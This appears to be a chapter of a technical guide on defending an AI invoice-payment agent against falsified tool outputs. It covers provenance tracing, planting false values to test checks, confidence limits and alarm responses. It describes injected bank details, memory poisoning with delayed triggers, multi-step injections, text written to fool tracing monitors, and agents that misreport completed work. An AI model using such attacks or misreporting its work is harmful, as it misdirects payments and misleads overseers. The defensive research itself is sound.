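A host without a list of critical data can wait until the agent proposes a consequential action and then work backwards. It finds the values the action depends on, then the values those came from, until it reaches tool outputs or messages. It needs to check only these values before it allows the action.

### Tracing a payment back to its sources

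Suppose the invoice company wrote its list when all its suppliers billed in pounds. The list covers the recipient's account, the amount and the approval, but no exchange rate. The agent now proposes to pay £7,912 to the first supplier that bills in euros. A complete trace would look like this:

| Part of the payment | What it depends on | Where the agent got it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of £7,912 | The total of €9,200 | Calculation tool |
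| Amount of £7,912 | The rate of 0.86 | Web page |
| Total of €9,200 | €4,200, €3,150 and €1,850 | The three invoices |
| Recipient's account | The number in this supplier's entry | Supplier record |
| Decision to pay now | The manager's approval | The manager's message |
| Decision to pay now | The delivery date | Delivery note |

The trace leads to the exchange rate because the agent needed it to convert €9,200 to £7,912. It also leads to the delivery date, which became critical only when the manager made delivery a condition. The host can now check both as if they had been on the list from the start, by comparing the rate with another publisher's and rereading the delivery note.

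That leaves eight values to check instead of 200. The illustrative check from the previous section detects 95% of alterations and flags 1% of correct values. It raises at least one false alarm in 7.7% of clean runs when it checks eight values, compared with 86.6% when it checks all 200. It catches an altered critical value 95% of the time if the trace always includes that value, and 85.5% of the time if the trace misses it in one run out of ten.

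Some links are certain because the host recorded them. If a trusted program converted the euros, its record lists both inputs. Other links arise inside the model, which reads the whole context and then writes a number or decides to act. The host has to infer which parts of the context mattered, often using a second language model.

### How AuthorityFlow checks a pending call

AuthorityFlow, the system in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, traces each argument of a tool call in this way. It assumes that an attacker can write e-mails, reviews or transaction notes that the agent will read, but can't change the user's request, the tools or protected records. It works as follows:

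1. It divides every tool output into source spans, which are pieces of text with a single origin. In a bank transaction, for example, the amount is one span and the note that the sender typed is another. Each span gets a high, low or unknown level of authority, and text that merely claims to be official doesn't get a higher one.
2. From the user's request, the tool descriptions and the spans, it works out which span may support which fact in this task. It fixes these permissions before it examines any proposed value, so that later text can't change them.
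3. When the agent proposes a call, it lists the facts that each argument needs, including intermediate ones.
4. For each fact, it finds the evidence in the context and the source spans that contain it.
5. It tests whether the evidence supports the fact, and whether every span behind the evidence may support that fact.

In symbols, a fact f with evidence E passes if

V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ A(E, f)

is true. S means that the evidence supports the fact, and A means that all its spans have permission to do so. An argument passes only if all its facts pass, and the call goes ahead only if all its critical arguments pass.

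Suppose the number from the "new bank details" e-mail has reached the payment call. The check might then look like this:

| Argument | Fact it needs | Source span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | The invoices add up to €9,200 | Result of the calculation tool | Passes |
| Amount | One euro is worth £0.86 | Rate field of the exchange-rate page | Passes |
| Account | The supplier's account has this number | Body of an e-mail | Fails |

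The e-mail supports the third fact, since it states the number, but it is not authorised to determine a supplier's account. This is why the two tests are separate. An authorised source can also fail to support the fact, for example if it gives the rate for dollars instead of euros.

AuthorityFlow checks where a value came from, so it would accept an incorrect rate of 1.16 if the page's own rate field contained it. Its trace helps with that error by showing the host that the payment depends on a rate and that the rate's accuracy needs checking.

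### What the benchmark measured

In the 144-task test described in the previous section, AuthorityFlow cut successful attacks from 134 to 13 on the Qwen3.6-27B agent and from 83 to 8 on the GPT-4o agent.

Defences against injected commands stopped far fewer attacks. On the Qwen agent, 100 attacks got past Spotlighting, which marks external text so the model can recognise it, and 114 got past MELON, which reruns the task without the user's request and compares the tool calls.

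The number of attack-free tasks that the agent completed fell from 130 to 119 with Qwen and from 118 to 106 with GPT-4o. This is the paper's nearest measure of false blocks, which it doesn't count directly. The paper also gives no figures for time or tokens, although it names the verifier's overhead as something to reduce.

Stopping a false payment also doesn't ensure that the agent makes the right one. Under attack, the Qwen agent completed 39 of the 144 original tasks with AuthorityFlow, compared with 5 without it. An optional step proposes a corrected value and verifies it in the same way. With this step, the agent completed 84 tasks, and the number of successful attacks stayed at 13.

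Removing one part of the system at a time shows what each contributes:

| Version | Attack-free tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 119 | 13 |
| No tracing through intermediate facts | 82 | 17 |
| The same permissions for every task | 86 | 11 |
| No test of whether the source has permission | 125 | 90 |
| No test of whether the evidence supports the fact | 121 | 41 |

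On this benchmark, tracing through intermediate facts mainly prevents false blocks. Without it, a calculated amount such as £7,912 would probably look unsupported, because no source contains that figure. Most of the protection comes from checking the source's permission.

### Following influence through rewording, decisions and memory

A value can affect an action without appearing in any argument. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for three kinds of influence. The agent may copy or reword what it read, decide differently because of it, or store it in memory and use it in a later session. In the invoice example, the delivery date affects only the decision to pay, and the "new bank details" reach the payment through memory.

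NeuroTaint first builds a graph of the run. Each tool call is a node, and labels show which sources reached it. When the agent stores a record in memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves the record.

For each consequential action, NeuroTaint then compares the arguments with the sources that could have reached them. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source text, for shared strings, and for similar meaning, including in short passages of a long source. If none of these tests finds a match, it describes two versions of the run to a language model, the real one and one in which a neutral text such as "No relevant information found" replaces the source. If the model judges that the agent would not have made the same call in the second version, NeuroTaint treats the source as having influenced the decision.

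This last test can find the delivery date, which no text comparison would connect with the payment. But it replaces one source at a time, so it can fail when two sources contain the same value. If the false account number is in both an e-mail and the agent's notes, replacing either one alone would not change the payment, and both would appear to have no influence.

The string test works poorly on short numbers. It divides the length of the longest common subsequence by the length of the shorter text and reports a match at 0.15 or above. If it counts characters, a four-digit amount matches any source that shares a single digit with it, since 1/4 is more than 0.15. Tracing amounts requires a stricter rule, such as an exact match or a repeated calculation.

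### The test against FIDES

Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, material from an untrusted source influences a consequential action. The other half have no such influence, though most still contain both an untrusted source and a consequential action. The agents used GPT-4.1-mini, and a scenario counted as flagged if NeuroTaint flagged at least three of five runs. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, which labels data by source and treats a path from an untrusted source to an action as evidence of influence.

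| Kind of scenario | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Influence through several rounds of rewording | 35 of 42 | 31 of 42 |
| Influence across sessions or between agents | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Influence on the decision only | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| All scenarios with influence | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| No influence, but source and action share a topic | 14 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
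| All scenarios without influence | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |

NeuroTaint detected 93.5% of the influences and raised false alarms in 8% of the scenarios without one. FIDES detected 54% and raised false alarms in 53%, so it was almost as likely to raise an alarm when there was no influence as when there was one. The difference was largest for influences that passed through memory, because FIDES keeps no record of a source after the session that read it ends.

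The 8% may be too favourable. Cai and colleagues raised the semantic similarity threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If these policies applied to the scenarios without influence, the test made false alarms less likely in exactly the cases where they could occur. A host can't adjust the threshold this way in normal use, because it can't identify the clean runs. NeuroTaint also flagged all 14 scenarios in which the action merely concerned the same subject as the source.

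False links matter less when the aim is to find critical data, because each one only adds a value to check. Missing a link is worse, since a critical value may then go unchecked. A builder can therefore set the thresholds lower than someone who treats every link as an alarm. The builder also has to list trusted tools as sources in NeuroTaint's policy file. NeuroTaint follows only the sources listed there, so a mistyped number in the supplier record would otherwise go unnoticed.

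NeuroTaint analyzes the record of a run after the run has finished. The analysis took an average of 0.25 seconds per run, and each question to the language model used an average of 457 tokens. A host could wait that long before making a payment, but Cai and colleagues didn't test whether NeuroTaint could block actions during a run. Their scenarios are also short, while an agent that works for days may have hundreds of sources, each of which could need its own question.

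### Finding the actions to start from

A trace needs a starting point. NeuroTaint takes its consequential actions from the policy file. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* doesn't explain how AuthorityFlow chooses which arguments to treat as critical.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) helps with this step, though less than its title suggests. The analysis starts from a fixed set of sensitive operations, such as running commands, writing files, using the network and calling external tools. Cui describes the method as adding to such a list instead of replacing it. The method examines an agent's source code before the agent runs and collects evidence about each operation it finds, including whether outside input can reach the operation and whether a safeguard limits it.

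In one example, three tools each run a command. The first puts the agent's input straight into the command. The second overwrites the input with a constant, so the agent has no influence. The third passes the input to the command only if it is on a list of permitted values. A search that looks only for sensitive operations would treat all three alike.

Cui ran the analysis on 67 agent projects. It found 23,866 candidate operations in about 51 minutes on an ordinary laptop. There was evidence that some input could reach 41.2% of them, and signs of a safeguard for 12.9%. Evidence of reachable input was present for 84.1% of file writes but only 11.3% of calls to external tools, which would probably include calls to a payment service.

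These percentages describe only what the program found. Cui gives no recall or precision because independent reviewers had not finished assessing the operations. Cui separately reproduced 22 behaviours. One is a confirmed vulnerability, one is still under review, and in the other 20, safeguards or normal conditions of use prevented harm. This set is too small and selective to show how often the analysis is right.

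A builder can use such a scan to draft the list of consequential actions, then add the ones it missed. The scan can't find the critical data, because the invoice agent's source code shows only that the model fills in the payment's arguments. A number may come from a different e-mail or web page in each run.

### Recording everything and tracing after an incident

If tracing before every action is too slow or too uncertain, the host can record the whole run and trace only after something goes wrong.

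Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTriage*, reconstruct what happened from such records without using a language model. Their program accepts three kinds of link:

- The agent software recorded that one event led to another.
- A request and a result have the same call identifier.
- The software recorded which part of a source went into which argument.

Two events don't count as linked just because one followed the other or because they contain the same text. The program starts from the last completed consequential action and works backwards along the links, ignoring everything else. If necessary evidence is missing, it reports that it can't reach a conclusion.

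AgentTriage got the whole diagnosis right, including the required evidence, in 85.8% of 120 test cases from five agent systems. A language model given the same records did so in 68.3%. AgentTriage took 6 to 12 milliseconds per case, and running it again with the same records and rules gives the same diagnosis.

The strict rule for links means that AgentTriage can miss real connections. In one case, a user's request and the file the agent wrote contained the same text. AgentTriage established that the request led to the write, but not that the text came from the request, because the software had not recorded that link. It also doesn't trace data that was reworded or that influenced a decision, and it misses events that nobody recorded. For long runs, a builder would have to change the starting point. Otherwise, if the invoice agent paid the supplier and then sent a confirmation e-mail, AgentTriage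 would examine the e-mail instead of the payment.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) looks for the place in a program's code where false data first entered. In its main example, a research agent gave wrong information about Nvidia's share price. The log pointed to a falsified document in the agent's knowledge base, but it didn't record individual function calls. After using the log to rule out some calls, an analyst still had 1,518 to consider.

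The tool Origin groups a program's functions by the kind of information source they use and lets an analyst ask which data could flow from one group to another. In eight attack incidents on five applications, the analyst found the correct entry point each time, usually with two queries. In one attack, a chat message entered the agent's memory and a later conversation retrieved it. The analyst traced the two stages separately and connected them through the database table that both used.

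Cai, Kim and Liu limit Origin to applications in which the program fixes the order of the steps. This excludes most long-running agents, whose model chooses the next step during the run. Their example still shows why function arguments should be logged. If the log contains the arguments of the function that loaded the false document, the analyst can name the file to remove. Otherwise, the analyst can only tell the developers where to add a log entry for next time.

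Tracing after an incident can't stop the first wrong payment, deletion or message. The company may recover the money, but that depends on the recipient or the bank. With the trace, the company can still prevent a repeat by removing the false record and its copies from memory, looking for other runs that used the same value, and adding the exchange rate to its list.

It also depends on someone noticing the incident. A supplier that receives too little will complain, but one that receives £10,672 for a bill of £7,912 may not, and then nobody starts a trace.

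### When the trace misses a dependency

AuthorityFlow relies on a language model to list the facts behind an argument, and an omission makes the check easier to pass. The argument passes if

V(f₁) ∧ V(f₂) ∧ … ∧ V(fₘ)

is true, so each missing fact removes a condition. If the model lists the euro total but forgets the exchange rate, AuthorityFlow never checks where the rate came from.

The data can also mislead the model that does the tracing, because the model has to read the evidence to judge what it supports, and an attacker may have written some of that evidence. For example, an attacker could e-mail a false account number and claim that it matches the supplier record. If the model accepted this claim, it would attribute the number to the record and let it pass.

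The five systems differ in how far they depend on a model's judgment, and in what their tests reveal about missing links:

| System | What determines the links | Evidence on missing links |
|---|---|---|
| AuthorityFlow | A language model | No direct count, but 13 of 144 attacks succeeded |
| NeuroTaint | Text comparison, then a language model | 13 of 200 influences missed |
| Cui's analysis | Rules applied to source code | No recall figure |
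| AgentTriage | Recorded links only | 13% of the links in the human reference missing |
| Origin | Rules applied to source code, and labels from developers | Correct entry point in all eight incidents |

The best evidence on AuthorityFlow comes from changing the verifier, the model that does the tracing and checking. With Qwen3.6-27B as the verifier, 13 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 119 attack-free tasks. With GPT-4o, 22 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 109 tasks, and with Llama-3.3-70B, 35 attacks succeeded and it completed 90. The method's security depends heavily on the verifier. The test doesn't separate missing facts from other mistakes, such as misjudging a source's permission.

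The best verifier was also the same model as the agent. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* suggests the other verifiers did worse partly because they didn't match the agent. A matching verifier may reconstruct the agent's reasoning more easily, but it may overlook the same things the agent does.

NeuroTaint's test counts missed links. Of the 13 that NeuroTaint missed, ten involved rewording or memory. In the other three, its language model failed to detect an influence on a decision. The model also outputs a confidence score, but Cai and colleagues warn that it is not a calibrated probability.

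The attacks in both benchmarks target the agent, and neither paper tests text written to deceive the tracing model. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* leaves robustness against such deception to future work. The other three systems avoid this risk because no language model reads the attacker's text to decide what depends on what. They still miss links, mainly those that nobody recorded or that exist only inside the model.

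A builder can limit the damage in three ways. The first is to let the trace add values to a fixed list but never remove any. If the trace misses the account number, the host still checks it because it is on the list, so the result is no worse than with the list alone.

The second is to have the agent do its calculations and lookups through tools that record their inputs. Many links that would otherwise be inferred are then recorded, and the language model only has to infer the rest.

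The third applies to calculated values, which the host can recompute from the inputs in the trace. If the trace contains only the three invoices, the result is €9,200 instead of £7,912, which shows that an input is missing. AuthorityFlow's test of whether the evidence supports the fact can also catch this omission, but it relies on a language model, whereas a program can do the multiplication exactly.

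No such calculation exists for a decision. If the trace leaves out the delivery date, the payment call still has the correct amount and account, and nothing in it shows that the manager's condition has been forgotten. The host can reduce this risk by storing each approval with a separate field for each condition and a reference to the document that would satisfy it. This records a link from the payment to the delivery note, so the host can look up the date without asking a model what the decision depended on.

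## Testing a check and deciding what an alarm should trigger

The invoice company may now have digests, origin rules, a range test and a trace, each with a known weakness. It still doesn't know how many false values would get past all four together. To find out, it has to plant false values in realistic tasks and count how many go undetected.

### Four runs of each task

A test case consists of one task and one planted false value. The company runs each case four times, on a copy of its systems with a simulated bank:

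| | Correct data | One altered value |
|---|---|---|
| Check off | How often the agent completes the task | How often it adopts the false value |
| Check on | False alarms, and tasks the check prevents | Detection, remaining adoption, and tasks completed anyway |

Without the runs in the upper row, the company couldn't tell whether the check had prevented a wrong payment or the model would have avoided it anyway. The model, tools and starting files must be the same in all four runs. An agent's behavior also varies by chance, so the company needs many cases before it can draw conclusions.

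The procedure is as follows:

1. List the critical fields, and have someone outside the design team choose more and keep them secret.
2. Alter one value per case after the tool has returned it, and log the original, the altered value and the step.
3. Confirm from the host's log that the altered value entered the agent's context.
4. Alter some values early and some just before the payment, and spread some attacks over several messages.
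5. Give a tester the complete design of the check and have them try to get past it.
6. Count detection, false alarms, adoption and completed tasks separately.

The grader needs the correct values, and the agent must not see them. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) built more than 10,000 computer tasks this way in *Gym-Anything*. Their grader uses facts from the scripts that set up each task, such as the location of a tumour in a medical scan. They also found that agents' reports on their own work were unreliable, while screenshots and logs showed the actual state of the software. The grader for the invoice test should therefore read the simulated bank's ledger and ignore the agent's statement that it paid the supplier.

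### Whether the false value reached the agent

In about a third of the runs in one of Tao and Yin's tests, no altered output reached the agent. A builder has to leave such runs out, because counting them as misses would understate the detection rate and counting them as prevented wrong payments would overstate the protection.

Memory attacks can fail at more points. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) defines success separately for writing the false content, retrieving it and using it. The MemoryDojo test by Yang and colleagues makes a similar distinction. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents saved the planted text in 98% of cases on average and acted on it in 60%. Agents using two of the four models retrieved it about 94% of the time. A check on new records therefore faces more attacks than a check just before the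 payment, so each check's detection rate should be calculated from the number of attacks that reach it.

Planted text can also reach the agent without affecting it. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against injected instructions (a different system from Agent-Sentry). Each time a tool returns something, AgentSentry saves the agent's state and has the model propose its next action again with suspicious passages removed, without executing anything. If the model no longer proposes the original action, those passages were probably steering the agent. AgentSentry then deletes them and lets the agent continue.

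Zhang and colleagues also wrote 36 attacks designed to defeat this method, but only 19 of them worked on an undefended agent. AgentSentry stopped 17 of those 19, or 89%. Counting all 36 would have raised the rate to 94% by including attacks that failed even without a defence.

### Early errors and attacks spread over many steps

A test that alters a value only just before the payment skips the summaries, notes and calculations that could hide the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and looked for the earliest error that led to each failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of its two collections, that error came at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. A language model did the labelling, and nobody has yet measured how far people agree with it, although in 59% of the 88 runs the error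 it chose was within one step of the mistake that a human had marked as decisive.

A defence that stops every attack in short test tasks can still miss attacks in longer ones. With AgentSentry in place, none of the 949 attacks on AgentDojo, whose tasks are mostly short, succeeded against any of three models. Zhang and colleagues then built longer workflows in which an attack waited for a trigger, passed through memory or came from several sources. Here, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and protection weakened as the workflows grew longer. AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 clean workflows, compared with 2 to 5 of 97 on AgentDojo.

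*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a single injected message with injections spread over several steps. Its benchmark has 644 cases, and the attacker adapts to what the agent does. When the attacker spread the injections out, the success rate rose from 62.5% to 79.9% against GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 21.5% against GPT-5.1. Both methods failed every time against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The single message was a fixed text, so part of the difference may come from the attacker's ability to adapt, but allowing more steps raised the success rate more than allowing more rounds of rewriting.

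How well a check works also depends on the kind of attack, which an average over all attacks would hide. A classifier for malicious instructions cut the success rate of these spread-out injections against GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%. For attacks through memory, it cut the rate only from 63.3% to 31.6% with GPT-4o and from 48.0% to 41.2% with Qwen-3.

AgentLAB's attacks try to change what the agent does, mostly without falsifying a value. An account number has to appear in full somewhere, which is why ROPE stopped every AgentLAB attack in the earlier test. An approval is easier to undermine gradually. One message might say that the supplier's delivery notes always arrive late, another that the manager dislikes delays, and a third that the goods are probably in the warehouse. Together they might lead the agent to pay without the delivery note, even though none of them is a false approval. The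 test should include such sequences.

Checking each step separately can miss some attacks on an agent's memory. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, one of the researchers describes a University of Calgary study of 2,614 simulated attack runs on agents with memory. Two kinds of attack, whose effects became apparent only in later interactions, could get past evaluations that looked only at individual steps. In one, the agent's behaviour drifted slowly, and in the other, planted text did nothing until a trigger appeared.

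In half of the attacks in AgentSentry's longer workflows, the agent sent a permitted message to a permitted recipient, but it had first collected information that the user hadn't asked for. A rule that compares neighbouring steps reduced the number of these 48 attacks that succeeded from 43 to 7. For attacks that changed the recipient, removing the rule affected only one case, because a single step was enough to reveal the change. The company should therefore grade each run to its end, and for memory attacks continue into later tasks.

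### Hidden fields and an attacker who knows the check

Designers tend to test the fields they thought of, which are also the fields their check covers. If an outsider adds the delivery date or a credit note to the test, the result shows how the check handles critical data that the designers left off the list. The company should report the results for these fields separately. Once the designers have seen a miss and corrected the check, that field is no longer hidden, and the next test needs a new one.

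Planted values can also have superficial features that make them easy to detect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit of benchmarks for locating agents' errors, in which simple programs matched GPT-4.1 by using superficial clues. A check could likewise learn to recognize planted account numbers if they all come from the same fictional bank. The tester should draw false values from the same range as real ones and set aside some tasks that aren't used to develop the check.

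A tester who knows how a check is designed can target its weak points. In the invoice example, the tester could try a rate just inside the permitted range, the account of a similarly named supplier, or a list with one permitted and one forbidden recipient. The two attacks that got past AgentSentry in the adapted test both supplied a false recipient as ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues list this as a remaining limit because their method looks for text that tries to control the agent and can't judge whether a plausible value is true. If none of the 19 working attacks had used a false recipient, AgentSentry would have appeared to stop them all.

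### How many runs are enough

Suppose the check catches the false value in all 60 altered runs. If its true miss rate were m, the probability of seeing no miss in n independent runs would be (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 60, this is 4.9%. In other words, a check that misses about one false value in 20 could still pass the test. A quick approximation is 3/n. The number of runs grows quickly with the ambition of the claim, and grows further if the check misses one:

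| Miss rate to rule out | Altered runs needed with no miss | Altered runs needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

Zhang and colleagues report 949 attacks with no successes, and put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.39%. They use a two-sided interval, which gives a slightly higher limit than a one-sided one. By that method, the limit for 60 runs would be 6.0%, so a builder should compare only limits calculated the same way.

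Only runs in which the altered value reached the agent count towards n. If it reached the agent in 40 of the 60 runs, the limit rises from 4.9% to 7.2%. Repeating a task also adds less information than running a new one. If the company runs ten tasks six times each, and every repeat of a task ends the same way, the 60 runs provide only as much information as ten, and the limit is 25.9%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends treating each task as a cluster when calculating uncertainty.

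The limit applies to the mixture of cases in the test, and the check may miss changes to one field much more often than changes to the others. Suppose the company alters four fields, each at an early and a late step, and runs each of the eight combinations eight times. With no misses in 64 runs, the overall limit is 4.6%, but the limit for late changes to the account number, based on only eight runs, is 31.2%. To rule out a miss rate of 5% for each combination, the company needs 59 runs of each, or 472 in total. It could save effort by testing the account number and the approval more thoroughly than the other fields.

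Measuring the false alarm rate takes even more runs, because most real runs are clean. AgentSentry intervened in 2 of 97 clean tasks with GPT-4o, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.25% to 7.25% for its false alarm rate. If a check with that result catches 95% of altered runs, and one run in 1,000 is altered, the share of its alarms that are real could be anywhere from 1.3% to 28%. Ruling out a false alarm rate of 0.1% or higher with 95% confidence takes 2,995 clean runs without an alarm. The company can collect these runs easily by letting the check run during normal work without acting on its alarms, while a person examines each alarm.

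### An alarm has to remove the false value

Detecting an error is useful only if something changes as a result. In 68 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses completely removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the false belief, so it returned to the same problem.

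All of these runs had failed, so the sample excludes cases in which a response worked, but it still shows a common way for responses to fail. For example, if the host flags the exchange rate and asks the agent to reconsider, the agent may fetch a correct rate but still pay the amount it calculated with the old one.

An illustrative model in the same paper shows how much successful correction matters. At each step, a correct run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without correction, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error, about 64% survive.

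Sending the alarm to the agent as advice is the weakest response. In *Sell Me This Stock*, the model received flags on the manipulated data and kept relying on it. Aggarwal and colleagues had a separate model review finished runs and tell the agent what was still missing. This raised the success rate on their longest tasks from 11.5% to 14.0%, or about five more tasks out of 200, which could be chance. The host should therefore block the flagged value and everything calculated from it, instead of relying on the agent to act on the alarm.

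### Fetching the value again

If independent evidence is available, the host can fetch the value again and let the agent continue. This takes seconds and often requires no human time. For an exchange rate, the host would get the rate from another publisher, replace the false rate in its records and recalculate the payment.

Continuing after a correction saves many tasks. In a test with 560 attacks, agents completed 92.3% of their tasks when AgentSentry removed the harmful passage and let them continue, compared with 55.4% when it stopped the task at every alarm. No attack succeeded either way. These attacks were injected instructions, which the defence can delete. A false value needs a correct replacement, so a builder can't expect the same gain where there is no second source for that value.

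Checks that agree may all rely on the same source, in which case their agreement isn't independent confirmation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

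### Stopping before the action

When two sources disagree about an account number and the host can't tell which is right, it should hold the payment. The agent can continue reconciling other invoices, as long as nothing it does depends on the disputed number.

The host has to place this stop immediately before the payment and again before any retry, because the payment may have gone through even if the agent receives no confirmation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which agents that tried again after a lost confirmation repeated the action in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, attaching a unique key to every request reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%, because the receiving service could recognise a repeat. The host should create the key and use the same one for any retry, because the model may word its second request differently.

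### Restoring an earlier state

If a false value has spread through the agent's notes, correcting one copy isn't enough. The host can return the agent to a state saved before the value arrived and let it repeat the work, but this requires knowing when that was. If errors usually enter in the first fifth of a run, the most recent saved state will often contain them.

Restoring also has a limited reach. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* judged that it would have been sufficient in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. Several other controls would have reached more of the failures, though human review would have reached slightly fewer:

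| Control | Share of failed runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Requirements and limits fixed at the start of the task | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual state of files and services | 43% |
| Recording the origin of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

These are the labelling model's judgments about finished runs. Nobody ran the agents again with the controls in place, so the true effects could be smaller. Most of the errors were the agents' own wrong decisions and fabrications, which limits how far the ranking applies to falsified tool outputs.

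Restoring an agent from a backup erases its memory of anything it did afterward, but doesn't reverse actions such as bank payments. The paper cites demonstrations in which restored agents paid twice. Before restarting the agent, the host must therefore compare its log of completed actions with the bank's records and block the agent from repeating them. In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents had changed nothing outside their own systems, so the study's figures on restoring don't account for this problem.

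### Asking a person

A person can resolve a conflict that the host can't, for example by calling the supplier on a known number. But people also miss errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific problem.

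The alarm should therefore show the two conflicting values, the source of each and the exact payment that is pending. This information has to come from the host's records, not from the agent's explanation. "Does the supplier confirm this account number?" is a better question than "Approve this payment?"

The company should also measure how much work people do during the test. Another study cited in the paper compared two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

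### Matching the response to the cost of error

Holding a payment for review is worth its cost on average if

q · L > W,

where q is the probability that the alarm is real, L the loss if the company acts on the false value, and W the cost of the review and the delay. This assumes that the review finds the truth.

Suppose a review costs £20 and a payment to the wrong account loses the full £7,912. In the earlier example with one altered run in 1,000, 1.9% of alarms were real when the host checked only the five critical values. The expected loss per alarm is about £150, so the company should hold the payment. When the host checked all 200 values, only 0.11% of alarms were real, so the expected loss falls to about £9, less than the cost of a review.

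An automatic second check against independent evidence can change this result by raising q and leaving fewer alarms for a person to review. The loss also depends on which field is wrong. A rate of 0.88 instead of 0.86 costs £184, so a £20 review pays off only if at least 11% of such alarms are real.

For the invoice agent, the responses could look like this:

| Alarm | What an error could cost | Response |
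|---|---|---|
| The delivery date in an internal progress report has changed | A corrected report | Read the delivery note again and continue |
| Two publishers give different exchange rates | £184 for a small error, £2,760 for an inverted rate | Ask a third independent publisher, recalculate, and hold the payment if the conflict remains |
| The account number differs from the supplier record | £7,912, perhaps permanently | Hold the payment until a clerk has confirmed the number with the supplier |
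| A false record has spread through the agent's memory | Wrong values in later tasks | Pause actions that depend on it, restore an earlier state, and compare the log with the bank's records |
| The bank has not confirmed a payment | A second payment of £7,912 | Ask the bank for the status before sending anything again |

Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can cause losses that have no sensible price. The company should require a confirmed value before every such action, whatever the share of real alarms. It should also run the four-way test with the responses switched on and check that the simulated bank's ledger shows exactly one payment of the right amount to the right account, because a check can detect the false number and still lead the agent to pay twice.
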